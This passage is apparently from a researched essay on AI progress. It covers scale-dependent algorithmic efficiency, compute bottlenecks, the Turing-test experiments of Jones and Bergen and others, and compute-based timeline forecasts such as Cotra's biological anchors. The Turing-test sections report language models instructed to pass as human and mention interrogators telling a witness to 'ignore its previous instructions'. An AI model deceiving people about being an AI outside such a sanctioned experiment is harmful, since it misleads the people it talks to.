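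Multiplying the two gains gives 44, but the newest recipe with the newest text was only about 15 times as efficient as the oldest pair, a gain of 1.57 times a year. The gains seem to overlap, as they did in Gundlach's experiments. Both recipes were Transformers, so the largest change Gundlach found had already happened.

The choice of benchmark affects the result. Models trained on one large collection that includes scientific papers, computer code and patents did worse than models trained on an older set of ordinary web pages, probably because the test questions were in everyday English. Patel and Han also think that careful selection of text helps small models most, because their capacity is limited. In their view, better training recipes may have helped mainly by keeping very large runs from breaking down, which a small experiment can't measure.

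Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) argues that Gundlach's group may have underestimated how much depends on scale. The group assumed that mixture-of-experts designs save a factor of two in compute at every scale. Other researchers have made two higher estimates, one of 7-fold savings at 10^22 FLOP and one of 20-fold at 10^20, and in both the savings grow with scale. Using figures from an earlier version of Gundlach's paper, the essay also calculates that if training compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP, efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7.

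### What it costs to find a better method

Researchers may need a large computer to discover a method whose value shows only on a large computer. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale. Conversely, a laboratory that could run only small tests might reject a method that would have been excellent in a larger model. Forethought adds that a larger computer can make up for less skilful research. In 2026 even a badly built Transformer might be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, so researchers wouldn't need much insight to notice the advantage.

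Peter Barnett's 2025 study gives some evidence that small experiments are often enough. He listed 36 innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used to develop each. About half would still have been possible if no developer could use more compute than it took to train GPT-2. But this count treats all innovations as equally important, and Gundlach's results suggest that a few matter far more than the rest.

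In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well researchers' labour can replace compute in AI research by estimating the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, more labour can always make up for a fixed amount of compute, but if it is below 1, fixed compute caps output. Forethought's formula is an example of the second case, with a σ of about 0.83 and a ceiling of 32.

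One study used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, when wages rose and compute became much cheaper. If the price of labour doubles relative to compute, a firm that minimises its costs should use 2^σ times as much compute per worker. In the study's basic model σ was 2.58 (standard error 0.34), so that doubling would lead firms to use about six times as much compute per worker. By this estimate, firms can easily substitute labour and compute for each other.

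Whitfill and Wu then accounted for the growth of the models. If a laboratory needs experiments nearly as large as its best model, its progress depends on how many of those it can run. Ten times the compute doesn't allow any more of them if the best model has also become ten times larger. With this change, σ fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value makes no sense in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

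The data can't show which model is right. They include only 27 observations, each for one firm in one year, and the staff numbers include people who don't do research. The most serious problem is that Whitfill and Wu had a figure for research compute only for OpenAI in 2024. OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute that year, and Whitfill and Wu assumed the same ratio for every firm and year. This assumption makes the number of large experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong.

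Later economic work has not settled the question. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists compute for experiments as one possible bottleneck, along with human labour, training compute and data. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves compute for experiments out of its model and calls this an important restriction. Forecasts in which AI systems speed up AI research depend heavily on the answer.

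### Words heard and words read

People learn language from far fewer words than models do. By age 13, a child has heard fewer than 100 million words, according to the organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition to train language models on about that amount. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, which is more than 100,000 times as many.

Better training methods may not have closed much of this gap. Patel (2026), in *The sample efficiency black hole*, doubts that models have become much better at learning from a given amount of data in recent years. He thinks developers have mainly given them broader and better data. For video games, however, Florian Dorner found in 2021 that the experience the best programs needed was halving every 5 to 18 months, depending on the game and the level of skill.

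*I agree with Dwarkesh that the million-fold sample efficiency gap is real*, a reply to Patel, argues that such comparisons are "measuring the wrong loop". Training is wasteful, but it happens once. After that, a model can often learn to use an invented word from a single example in a conversation. Evolution also shaped the child's brain over a long period before the child heard any words, and word counts don't include that.

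The BabyLM results show that some language skills need much less text than developers normally use. In 2023 the best entries scored higher on the competition's tests than some models trained on trillions of words. The tests mostly covered grammar and basic understanding, though, and a model can learn these without learning many facts. The winning design in 2024 was trained both to predict the next word and to fill in missing ones. The organisers found that entries with more training compute tended to do better, even though they all had the same limit on words.

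More compute can therefore partly make up for less data. A child may be doing something similar. If a brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, that comes to about 4 × 10^23 FLOP in 13 years, or 4 × 10^15 for every word the child hears. The largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, used about 3 × 10^12 FLOP per word in training, less than a thousandth as much. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because much of the child's computation is used for seeing and moving. Developers also can't close the gap simply by training on the same text repeatedly. Patel and Han note that dozens of passes through a small, carefully chosen collection work less well than a larger collection of lower average quality.

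## The imitation game as played, and the size of the machines that passed

Early in 2000, the year Turing's forecast was for, Dartmouth College hosted the Loebner contest, an annual competition for conversation programs. Judges exchanged typed messages with six programs and four people. According to The Dartmouth's *College hosts computer IQ contest* (2000), the judges were right 91 per cent of the time after five minutes and 93 per cent after fifteen. Turing had expected no more than 70 per cent. One question that exposed the programs was what the letter M looks like upside down. Moor, the philosopher who coordinated the event, concluded in *The Status and Future of the Turing Test* (2001) that the result disconfirmed the forecast. Better programs may have been possible, since few serious AI researchers were trying to win.

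Later claims of success rested on very small trials. In 2014 the program Eugene Goostman made headlines by fooling 10 of 30 judges (33 per cent) in a contest. It posed as a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine, which gave it an excuse for bad English and missing knowledge. With so few judges, its true success rate could have been anywhere from about 17 to 53 per cent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* makes the same objection to two earlier programs, PC Therapist, which fooled half its judges in 1991, and Cleverbot, which did even better in 2011.

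The 30 per cent mark comes from Turing's forecast. His definition of the test was that a machine succeeds if interrogators are wrong as often as they are in a parlour game where a man pretends to be a woman. Researchers now usually ask whether interrogators can do better than guessing, so a machine has to fool them half the time.

Language models first did well in an easier two-player version of the game, in which the interrogator talks to one partner and decides whether it is a person. *Who are you?* (2026) describes an online game in which more than 1.5 million people had two-minute chats and identified bots correctly only 60 per cent of the time. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reports a test with a five-minute limit, in which interrogators judged OpenAI's GPT-4 to be human in 54 per cent of games and real people in 67 per cent.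 They also judged ELIZA, a 1960s program that uses simple rules to turn a user's statements into questions, to be human in 22 per cent.

The two-player game is easier for the machine because the interrogator has no person to compare it with. In three-player tests of older language models, interrogators picked out the machine more than 90 per cent of the time.

### Five minutes with two witnesses

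In 2025 the same researchers moved to the three-player game. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, May 2026) reports the results. They recruited 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each person played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator exchanged messages with a person on one side of a split screen and a machine on the other, and had up to five minutes to decide which was the person. Messages were limited to 300 characters. A typical game lasted 4.2 minutes and contained eight messages, so interrogators had little text to judge.

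The machines were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, and ELIZA. The language models were told that they were about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that they were human. They also received the rules and some recent news. In some games, GPT-4.5 and Llama were also given the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang.

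To meet Turing's 70 per cent mark, a machine has to win at least 30 per cent of its games.

| Machine | Games | Machine chosen as the human | Interrogator right | Students right | Prolific workers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 254 | 72.8% | 27.2% | 30.8% | 24.5% |
| Llama with persona | 247 | 56.3% | 43.7% | 54.6% | 35.3% |
| Llama without persona | 123 | 38.2% | 61.8% | 73.6% | 52.9% |
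| GPT-4.5 without persona | 141 | 35.5% | 64.5% | 72.3% | 57.9% |
| ELIZA | 133 | 23.3% | 76.7% | 81.7% | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 125 | 21.6% | 78.4% | 83.3% | 74.6% |

With the persona, both models easily beat Turing's 70 per cent mark in both groups. They also met the stricter standard, because interrogators did no better than chance against them. Interrogators even judged GPT-4.5 to be the human significantly more often than they did the real person. Without the persona, both models met the 70 per cent mark overall but narrowly missed it with the students. The students may have been better at identifying the models because they could ask each other about campus life.

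Turing's mark is quite low. ELIZA missed it by less than three percentage points with the Prolific workers, which is well within the margin of error for only 73 games. Some of the workers chose ELIZA as the human because they thought an AI would not be so rude or sarcastic. Judges in 2000 could not have reasoned that way, since they had never used a polite and knowledgeable chatbot. The difficulty of the game therefore depends partly on what interrogators expect from machines.

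### Longer games and another language

Five minutes might be too short, so Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 205 Prolific workers and fifteen-minute games. They replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn, with GPT-5. Interrogators were right in 41 per cent of games against GPT-5, 44 per cent against Llama and 83 per cent against ELIZA. They did somewhat better against Llama than the earlier Prolific workers had, but still no better than guessing.

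Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, tested ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish with no time limit. They expected it to fail because models are trained on far less Finnish than English, and everyday Finnish differs greatly from written Finnish. In 36 games lasting 30 to 100 minutes, 17 judges correctly identified the human, 16 mistook the machine for the human and 3 were undecided. With so few games, the true rate of correct answers could lie between about 30 and 65 per cent, all below 70 per cent.

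Many of the Finnish judges looked for colloquial language as a sign of a human writer. In the 23 exchanges where they gave this reason, they were right twice and wrong 15 times, usually because the model had written the more colloquial answer. The researchers helped the model by telling it roughly how long the person's answer was, so that length would not reveal which answer was the model's.

A model that passes in one setting may fail in another. Segersven and Henttonen mention an earlier test among rock climbers in which the model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear.

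### What the persona changed

Adding the persona roughly doubled GPT-4.5's win rate, from 35.5 to 72.8 per cent, and raised Llama's from 38.2 to 56.3 per cent. This small change in software took both models from losing most games to winning most of them, while their parameters and the hardware needed to run them stayed the same. If the persona filled a page of 3,000 characters at 8 bits each, it would take up 24,000 bits, about one part in 270 million of the storage Llama needs.

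The models could already write slang and short, evasive answers, and the page of text setting out the persona told them when to do it. Bergen told Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, that the models can appear human but may be worse at working out how to. The Finnish experiment suggests that a newer model can work out some of this itself. Segersven and Henttonen got their persona by describing the experiment to ChatGPT and asking it to suggest one. Its suggestions included forgetting details, changing its mind slightly and avoiding lists. The researchers did not run games without the persona, so nobody knows how much it helped.

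The persona effect is weak evidence about whether smaller or older machines could have passed. A page of instructions helps only a program that can follow them, and Meta needed an enormous amount of computing to produce such a program. Jones and Bergen also chose their persona and their two main models after trying five sets of instructions on seven models, so a typical combination would probably have done worse. The model clearly matters too, since GPT-4.5 did much better than Llama with the same persona. OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's size, so we can't tell whether hardware explains the difference.

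### Converting the winners into Turing's digits

Llama is the only winner whose size is public. At 16 bits each, its 405 billion parameters take up about 6.5 × 10^12 bits, or 810 gigabytes, which is 6,500 times Turing's figure. Developers often round parameters to 4 bits to save memory, usually with some loss of quality. Rounding Llama's parameters this way would reduce the ratio to about 1,600.

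| Program | Bits | Multiple of Turing's 10^9 |
|---|---|---|
| ELIZA, in the memory of the IBM 7094 it first ran on | 1.2 × 10^6 at most | 0.001 |
| Google's Gemma 3 270M, at 4 bits per parameter | 1.1 × 10^9 | 1.1 |
| The smallest Llama 3.1 model (8 billion parameters), at 4 bits | 3.2 × 10^10 | 32 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, at 4 bits | 1.6 × 10^12 | 1,600 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, at 16 bits | 6.5 × 10^12 | 6,500 |

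By Turing's date, the supercomputer ASCI White could probably have run the largest Llama model, since it had about seven times the necessary working memory. It performed roughly 5 × 10^12 FLOP/s, and the model needs about 8 × 10^11 FLOP per word fragment. ASCI White could therefore have written about six fragments per second, ignoring delays in moving data, which is faster than people type.

Meta used about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train Llama, which would have taken ASCI White about 240,000 years. In 2000, at least one laboratory had the hardware to run the model, but the software didn't exist. The hardware of the time was far too slow to train it with Meta's methods.

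### Whether 10^9 digits would be enough

Turing's store would hold 250 million parameters at 4 bits each. Gemma 3 270M, which Google released in August 2025, is about this size. Models this small can write grammatical sentences and follow short instructions, but they tend to get facts wrong, repeat themselves and lose track of a conversation after a few exchanges. Google recommends Gemma 3 270M for narrow jobs, such as sorting messages or picking names out of a text, and not for complex conversation.

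Neither Jones and Bergen nor Segersven and Henttonen report any games against a language model this small, so its chances are uncertain. At 8 bits per parameter, the store would hold 125 million parameters and, at Allen-Zhu and Li's 2 bits each, about 2.5 × 10^8 bits of facts. That is only a quarter of what Landauer thought a person remembers, but the lack of knowledge might not hurt the model much. Jones and Bergen found that interrogators who judged a witness human because it didn't know something were usually right, and the same reasoning could lead interrogators to mistake an ignorant machine for a person.

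Keeping to the point would be harder for a small model. Moor told The Dartmouth in 2000 that programs often missed the point of a question, and small models still do. But a small model would only have to beat ELIZA by about seven percentage points to fool interrogators 30 per cent of the time. If its developers trained it purely to chat like one kind of person, it might well manage that in a five-minute conversation. Fooling interrogators half the time, or for fifteen minutes, would be much harder.

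A good home computer of 2000 could perhaps have run such a model at one token per second, or about 225 words in five minutes, which is enough for several short replies. But Google trained Gemma 3 270M on about six trillion tokens, which took roughly 10^22 FLOP, and ASCI White would have needed about 60 years to do that much computation. If this kind of training were the only way to produce it, even a program small enough for Turing's store would have been out of reach in 2000.

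### Date, storage and method

If the forecast meant that people would know how to write the program by about 2000, it was about 25 years too early. Models clearly succeeded in the three-player game in 2025, although the two-player results show that they were getting close by 2023. Turing's 1952 estimate of at least a hundred years was too long. In 2024, GPT-4 passed roughly the jury test he had in mind, with one witness at a time, 28 years before the earliest date he allowed.

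Turing's storage estimate may still be right, because Llama's size shows only that 6,500 times as much is enough. Meta did not design Llama to be the smallest program that could chat for five minutes. It can also write computer code and answer questions in several languages, which it does not need to do to pass as an introverted teenager. Only a serious attempt to build a good player with 10^9 digits of storage could show whether the estimate was too low, and one failure would not settle the question.

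Turing was partly right about the method. Developers built the machines that passed by training them instead of writing the whole program by hand, and the later stages of training use rewards much as he proposed. The persona prompt also resembles his "unemotional" channel for giving orders. But he expected the teaching to take about as much work as a child's education. The largest Llama model needed vastly more text than a child's education does, mostly written for other purposes, and far more computing than he foresaw.

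### What the game leaves out

*Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, criticises the test for requiring deception and discouraging very intelligent behaviour, because a machine that seems too clever gives itself away. Turing partly acknowledged this problem when he suggested that the machine could make arithmetic mistakes on purpose.

The experiments support the objection. GPT-4o can write working computer code and ELIZA cannot, yet without a persona GPT-4o won no more games than ELIZA. GPT-4.5 had the same mathematical ability with and without its persona, but its win rate doubled with the persona. In UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*, Bergen explains that the models won by making humanlike mistakes, not by showing knowledge. Win rate is therefore poor evidence of whether a machine can do difficult work.

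Turing had imagined tougher questioning, which he compared to an oral examination. In his example, the interrogator asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in a sonnet. But interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of Jones and Bergen's games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. They were most accurate when they typed something strange or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions, though few tried this.

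The game is not completely trivial, however. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the interrogator knows that one of the two witnesses is a machine and can ask anything. The machine also has to seem more human than a real person who is trying to win. No program managed this reliably in the 75 years after Turing's paper, so the game did measure an ability that machines lacked, though one much narrower than human-level intelligence.

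Jones and Bergen suggest making the game harder by letting it run for hours, recruiting experts in AI or psychology, paying interrogators for correct answers and letting them practise with feedback. An expert with several hours could give both witnesses an unfamiliar problem and watch them work on it. Passing would then depend much more on reasoning and learning, and a store of 10^9 digits would be far less likely to be enough.

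## Forecasts based on computing power

Turing arrived at a date by guessing how much storage a machine would need and when engineers could supply it. Most later forecasters have started from computing power instead. They estimate how much human-level AI needs, extend the trend in how much developers can afford, and look for the year when that amount will be enough.

### From a hardware figure to a date

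In 2017 AI Impacts used a simple version of this method to forecast when hardware would match a brain at the cost of a person's wages. Let H be the FLOP/s per dollar required, C the FLOP/s that a dollar bought in 2017, and R the factor by which C grows each year. The wait in years is

T = log(H / C) / log R.

At the pessimistic end of the ranges, H was 433 times C. AI Impacts put R between 1.16, roughly the recent pace, and 1.78, the longer-run pace. The wait from that pessimistic starting point is 41 years at the slower rate and 10.5 years at the faster. With the lowest H and the highest C, the answer is −14 years, which would mean that the hardware had arrived in 2003.

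That formula covers only the hardware for running a finished program. A forecast for training needs more terms, because developers can also spend more on a single run, and better methods reduce the compute it takes. If F is the compute that training would need with today's methods and F0 is the largest run so far, the wait is

T = log(F / F0) / log(p × s × m) + d.

Here p, s and m are yearly growth factors for the computing a dollar buys, the money spent on the largest run, and the efficiency of the methods. The last term, d, is any further delay while people look for a program or training method that works at all.

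Suppose that human-level AI would take 10^30 FLOP with today's methods and that the largest run so far used 5 × 10^26, so developers need 2,000 times as much. Suppose also that each year a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing, spending grows 2.5-fold and methods improve threefold. Effective compute then grows 1.4 × 2.5 × 3 = 10.5-fold a year, and developers reach the target in log 2,000 / log 10.5 = 3.2 years. With d set to zero, slower growth or a higher requirement gives these results.

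| Assumption | Wait if training takes 10^30 FLOP | Wait if it takes 10^33 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| All the trends continue | 3.2 years | 6.2 years |
| Methods improve only 1.3-fold a year | 5.0 years | 9.6 years |
| Spending stops growing | 5.3 years | 10.1 years |
| Spending stops growing and methods improve only 1.3-fold a year | 12.7 years | 24.2 years |

Raising the requirement a thousandfold adds three years in the first row and more than eleven in the last. Someone confident of fast growth therefore doesn't need to know the requirement very precisely. The delay d is harder to estimate because no trend measures it. Setting it to zero means assuming that hardware is the bottleneck.

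### Moravec's and Kurzweil's dates

Moravec first forecast human-level AI for about 2010. According to Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* put the brain at 10^13 operations per second and predicted that supercomputers would be that fast by 2010. Japan's Earth Simulator passed that speed in 2002, eight years early, but human-level AI did not arrive with it. (Yudkowsky gives the year as 2008, but by then Roadrunner was a hundred times faster than 10^13 FLOP/s.)

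Ten years after the book, Moravec moved the date to the 2020s, mainly because he was now waiting for a $1,000 machine instead of a $20 million supercomputer. AI programs in 1998 typically ran on about 500 MIPS. If that much computing power cost $1,000, reaching his 100 million MIPS for the same price required a 200,000-fold improvement, or 17.6 doublings. Computers had doubled in capacity every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. Those rates give 2033, 2024 and 2016.

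Moravec's hardware forecast was about right. Nvidia's RTX 3080 graphics card, which went on sale for $700 in 2020, did about 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s. That matches the figure Grace got by converting his estimate, but the card's buyers had no human-level program to run on it.

Kurzweil was less accurate about hardware. In 2001 he expected $1,000 to buy 2 × 10^16 operations per second by 2023. At the 2025 price of a B200 accelerator, $1,000 bought about 10^14 FLOP/s, less than a hundredth of what he expected. If the price of computing halves every two and a half years, $1,000 will not buy that much until the mid-2040s.

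Kurzweil predicts human-level AI in 2029, and he has an open $20,000 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a machine will pass a Turing test by the end of that year. Each judge will interview every candidate for two hours, which is much harder for the machine than Turing's five minutes. If Kurzweil wins, he will have been right about the AI despite being badly wrong about the price of the hardware, which would suggest that human-level AI never required matching his estimate of the brain's computing power.

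### Cotra's biological anchors

Moravec and Kurzweil estimated the computing power needed to run a mind, and in 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much it would take to train one. Her draft report was about "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. According to Epoch AI's guide to the report, she used several biological quantities, or "anchors", to guess how much compute the training would need with the methods of 2020, then weighted the guesses by how plausible she found them.

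| Anchor | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime: a brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome: as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution: all the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
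| More than any of these | Not specified | 10% |

Cotra gives most of the weight to the neural-network anchors. These assume a network that does about as much computing as a brain for each second of experience and has a typical number of parameters for its kind. More parameters require more training data. The total computing needed for training also depends on the "horizon", which is how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the network better or worse. This is almost immediate for a network that predicts the next word, but for one learning to run a business, the results of a decision might take months to appear. Cotra's short horizons run from one second to 17 minutes, her medium ones up to 12 days and her long ones up to 32 years. She considered the horizon the largest source of uncertainty in the report.

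For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10^21 animals were alive at any time and that the average one computed as much as a nematode worm. A total of 10^41 FLOP over a billion years (3 × 10^16 seconds) works out to about 3,000 FLOP/s per animal. She gave the lifetime anchor little weight because engineers' first designs are usually less efficient than nature's. The lifetime anchor also implied a substantial chance that a training run the size of AlphaStar's would already have produced transformative AI. AlphaStar was DeepMind's 2019 program for playing the video game StarCraft II.

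Cotra then estimated when developers could afford these amounts. She assumed that computing would halve in price every two and a half years until it was a million times cheaper. After 2025, spending on the largest run would double every two years, up to 1 per cent of the largest country's GDP. Better methods would halve the compute needed every two to three years. These assumptions gave an 8 per cent chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47 per cent before 2050 and 78 per cent before 2100. The median year was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

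### The argument about 20 watts

Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach. He argued that the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing a mind requires at each level of knowledge, and that only the first has a clear trend. The brain is a single example of how much computing a mind needed when evolution built it, and researchers don't work the way evolution does.

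Yudkowsky compared forecasts based on computing power to forecasts based on energy use. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would have forecast that AI would arrive once engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. The energy comparison seems silly because people know how differently brains and chips use energy. He thought that comparing their computation would seem just as silly to anyone who knew how brains and future AI systems compute.

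He was also confident that a well-designed mind would need less computation than a brain. A fast serial processor can always do parallel work one step at a time, but the reverse isn't true, so some tasks may require a brain to do a huge amount of parallel work that a serial machine could avoid.

One of Yudkowsky's arguments was that if the compute needed halves only every two to three years, researchers using methods from before 2017 should have been able to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, with only about twice its compute. He thought this was plainly wrong. Later experiments by Gundlach and colleagues support him, since their estimate for the large models of 2017 was about 77 times as much compute.

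In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, said that Cotra's figures were meant to bound the date of transformative AI, not pinpoint it. He argued that by the time developers can afford to train a brain-sized network by brute force, somebody will probably have built transformative AI, either that way or more cheaply. A cleverer design would only bring the date forward, so the argument doesn't require the machine to resemble a brain.

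The bound depends on the brute-force method working, which Yudkowsky doubted. He suspected a scaled-up GPT would level off at roughly what people might expect of a GPT-4. Karnofsky thought something not far from GPT would probably succeed. Models have since gone well beyond GPT-4, which counts against Yudkowsky's guess, although developers have also changed how they train models.

Karnofsky also answered the point about 20 watts. He would take a forecast based on power seriously if AI had improved steadily as its power use rose, and if machines had started to show insect-like abilities when they used about as much power as an insect. He thought computation was a better measure, because extra power is useful mainly for doing more computation. This is a fair reply to the analogy, but it makes the argument depend more on the record of AI improving with compute than on the comparison with the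 brain.

A commenter on Karnofsky's reply noted that GPT-3 could learn from a huge supply of existing text, but that there may be no such supply for harder tasks. Another commenter answered that a company spending $10 billion on computing could spend a tenth as much on data, enough to employ 2,000 professionals at $100,000 a year for five years. That would help with tasks that people can demonstrate, but less with ones that nobody knows how to do.

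Yudkowsky expected AI sooner than Cotra did. Scott Alexander's essay *Biological Anchors* mentions that Yudkowsky had offered, not entirely seriously, even odds on 2030 in a bet with the economist Bryan Caplan.

### Why 2050 now looks late

In 2022, Cotra moved her estimate to 2040. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander blames most of the original error on her assumption about improvements in methods. He relies on a 2025 review by John Crox, who compared the forecast with later data. Cotra and Tom Davidson, who extended her model in 2023, had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year. It grew 10.7-fold a year, because physical compute grew 3.6-fold and methods improved threefold.

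Cotra assumed that methods would improve by only about 30 per cent a year. She wrote that she had spent less time on this assumption than on any other main part of the model. Her chief source was a study by Hernandez and Brown, which found that the compute needed to match the image classifier AlexNet halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate because she thought researchers could improve faster at a narrow test than at a transformative task. According to Alexander, later work showed that methods had improved faster on hard tasks at the frontier than on easy ones such as matching AlexNet.

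Cotra's middle anchor shows how much the growth rate matters. The anchor, 3 × 10^34 FLOP, was 3 × 10^11 times the roughly 10^23 FLOP that GPT-3 took in 2020. With 3.6-fold growth a year, developers would close that gap in about 2041, and with 10.7-fold growth, in about 2031. Cotra's median was later than 2041 partly because she expected spending to grow more slowly after 2025. When Crox put the new rates into Davidson's model, it gave 2030 instead of 2043.

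Alexander notes that 2030 matches current opinion, but that opinion could also be wrong. The calculation also treats better methods and more compute as independent. If many improvements help only in larger models, as Gundlach and colleagues found, slower growth in compute would also slow the measured improvement in methods, and would delay the forecast date by more than the formula suggests.

Alexander thinks the short-horizon anchor is already ruled out, because AI systems can do tasks that take people hours and still fall short of human-level AI. His evidence comes from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete by how long those tasks take people. But Cotra's horizon is the time feedback takes during training, which can differ from the length of the tasks a trained system can do. Developers trained these systems largely by having them predict the next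 word, which gives immediate feedback. The systems' success at long tasks may therefore mean that long training horizons are less necessary than Cotra feared.

### More computing than a lifetime

The simplest version of the lifetime anchor is 10^24 FLOP, which a brain doing 10^15 FLOP/s would perform in 32 years, or about 10^9 seconds. Epoch AI's guide gives about 10^27 FLOP before Cotra's final adjustment and 10^28 after it, presumably because she expected a machine to learn less efficiently than a child.

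Google trained its language model PaLM with about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP in 2022, which exceeds the simple figure of 10^24. The largest published estimate for a training run is about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025. That is 500 times the simple figure, but half of 10^27 and a twentieth of 10^28. Developers have disclosed little about training compute since 2024, so later models may have used more.

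More computing went into Grok 4 than a person's brain does by age 32 if the brain runs at less than 5 × 10^17 FLOP/s. That threshold is Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP divided by 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years. Carlsmith's main range for the brain's speed is entirely below it, ending at 10^17 FLOP/s.

Grok 4 was far better than most people at some tasks and worse than a child at others. If the brain falls within Carlsmith's range, a human lifetime's worth of compute is not enough for full human-level ability with the training methods of 2025. That is evidence of a software gap, since the brain's way of learning achieves more with less compute. A comparable method may still take a long time to find, because nobody knows how much of evolution's work on the brain a developer would have to repeat. The comparison does rule out the simple forecast that human-level AI will appear as soon as a training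 run uses as many FLOP as a human upbringing.

### What developers were short of in 2026

Companies were spending as if they needed much more hardware. Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77 per cent more than in 2025. They could not always buy what they wanted. In late 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company had chips it couldn't plug in because it lacked powered buildings for them. AI accelerators were also taking so much of the world's memory output that Micron, one of the three main manufacturers, announced in December 2025 that it would stop selling its Crucial brand to consumers.

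These shortages show that buyers valued extra computing highly, but not that computing was what human-level AI lacked. Companies need much of it to serve existing customers, so a firm can run out of chips even if it doesn't know how to build better AI.

Developers were also competing for people. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, collects estimates that the leading laboratories' staff grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, while the total number of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold a year. A 2024 estimate put researchers' salaries at about a third of the cost of training models. If hardware were the only thing missing, laboratories would have little reason to pay researchers so much.

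Developers also use much of their hardware to search for better software. According to one estimate in the paper, OpenAI used 10 per cent of its research and development compute in 2024 on final training runs and 90 per cent on experiments and models it didn't release. Whitfill and Wu had assumed a far smaller share for research. If the higher estimate is right, more hardware would help developers mainly by letting them try more ideas, and a shortage of hardware would slow progress in software.

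### Better algorithms on fixed hardware

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in a 2025 Forethought report on a software intelligence explosion that AI progress could accelerate without any new hardware if AI systems took over the work of improving AI. Better algorithms would make the systems better researchers, which would then find still better algorithms. Progress would accelerate if each doubling of total research effort more than doubled the efficiency of the software, which Eth and Davidson thought was plausible given the available measurements.

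Researchers writing for Epoch were more doubtful. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued that progress needs large experiments as well as clever researchers, so a million automated researchers might spend most of their time waiting for computers. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argued that existing data could not settle the question and called for experiments, such as giving research teams different amounts of labour and compute.

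Cunningham and colleagues tried to put a number on the feedback in 2026. They multiplied three quantities and asked whether the result exceeds 1:

return to research × effect of AI capability on research × effect of efficiency on AI capability > 1.

The return to research is the rate at which algorithms improve divided by the rate at which research effort grows. Both are estimated to grow about threefold a year, so the return is 1. Doubling the efficiency of the algorithms adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale of capability that combines many benchmarks. For the feedback to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must at least double research productivity, which requires a gain of about 15 per cent per point. A rough estimate of the gain since coding agents arrived is 9 per cent per point, so doubling efficiency raises research productivity by only about half. With fixed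 hardware and staff, each round of improvement would lead to a smaller one.

The answer depends heavily on numbers that outsiders can only guess. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, Epoch's best guess, the return to research rises to 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent estimate. But research effort may be growing more than threefold a year. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort grew fivefold a year while algorithms improved threefold, the threshold would rise to about 23 per cent.

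The 9 per cent figure is no more certain, because it depends on engineers' reports of their own productivity. Technical workers in a METR survey estimated their productivity gain from AI at 1.4- to 2-fold, while Anthropic reported a roughly fourfold gain for one of its 2026 models. The gain per point has been rising, so Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out it crossing the threshold soon.

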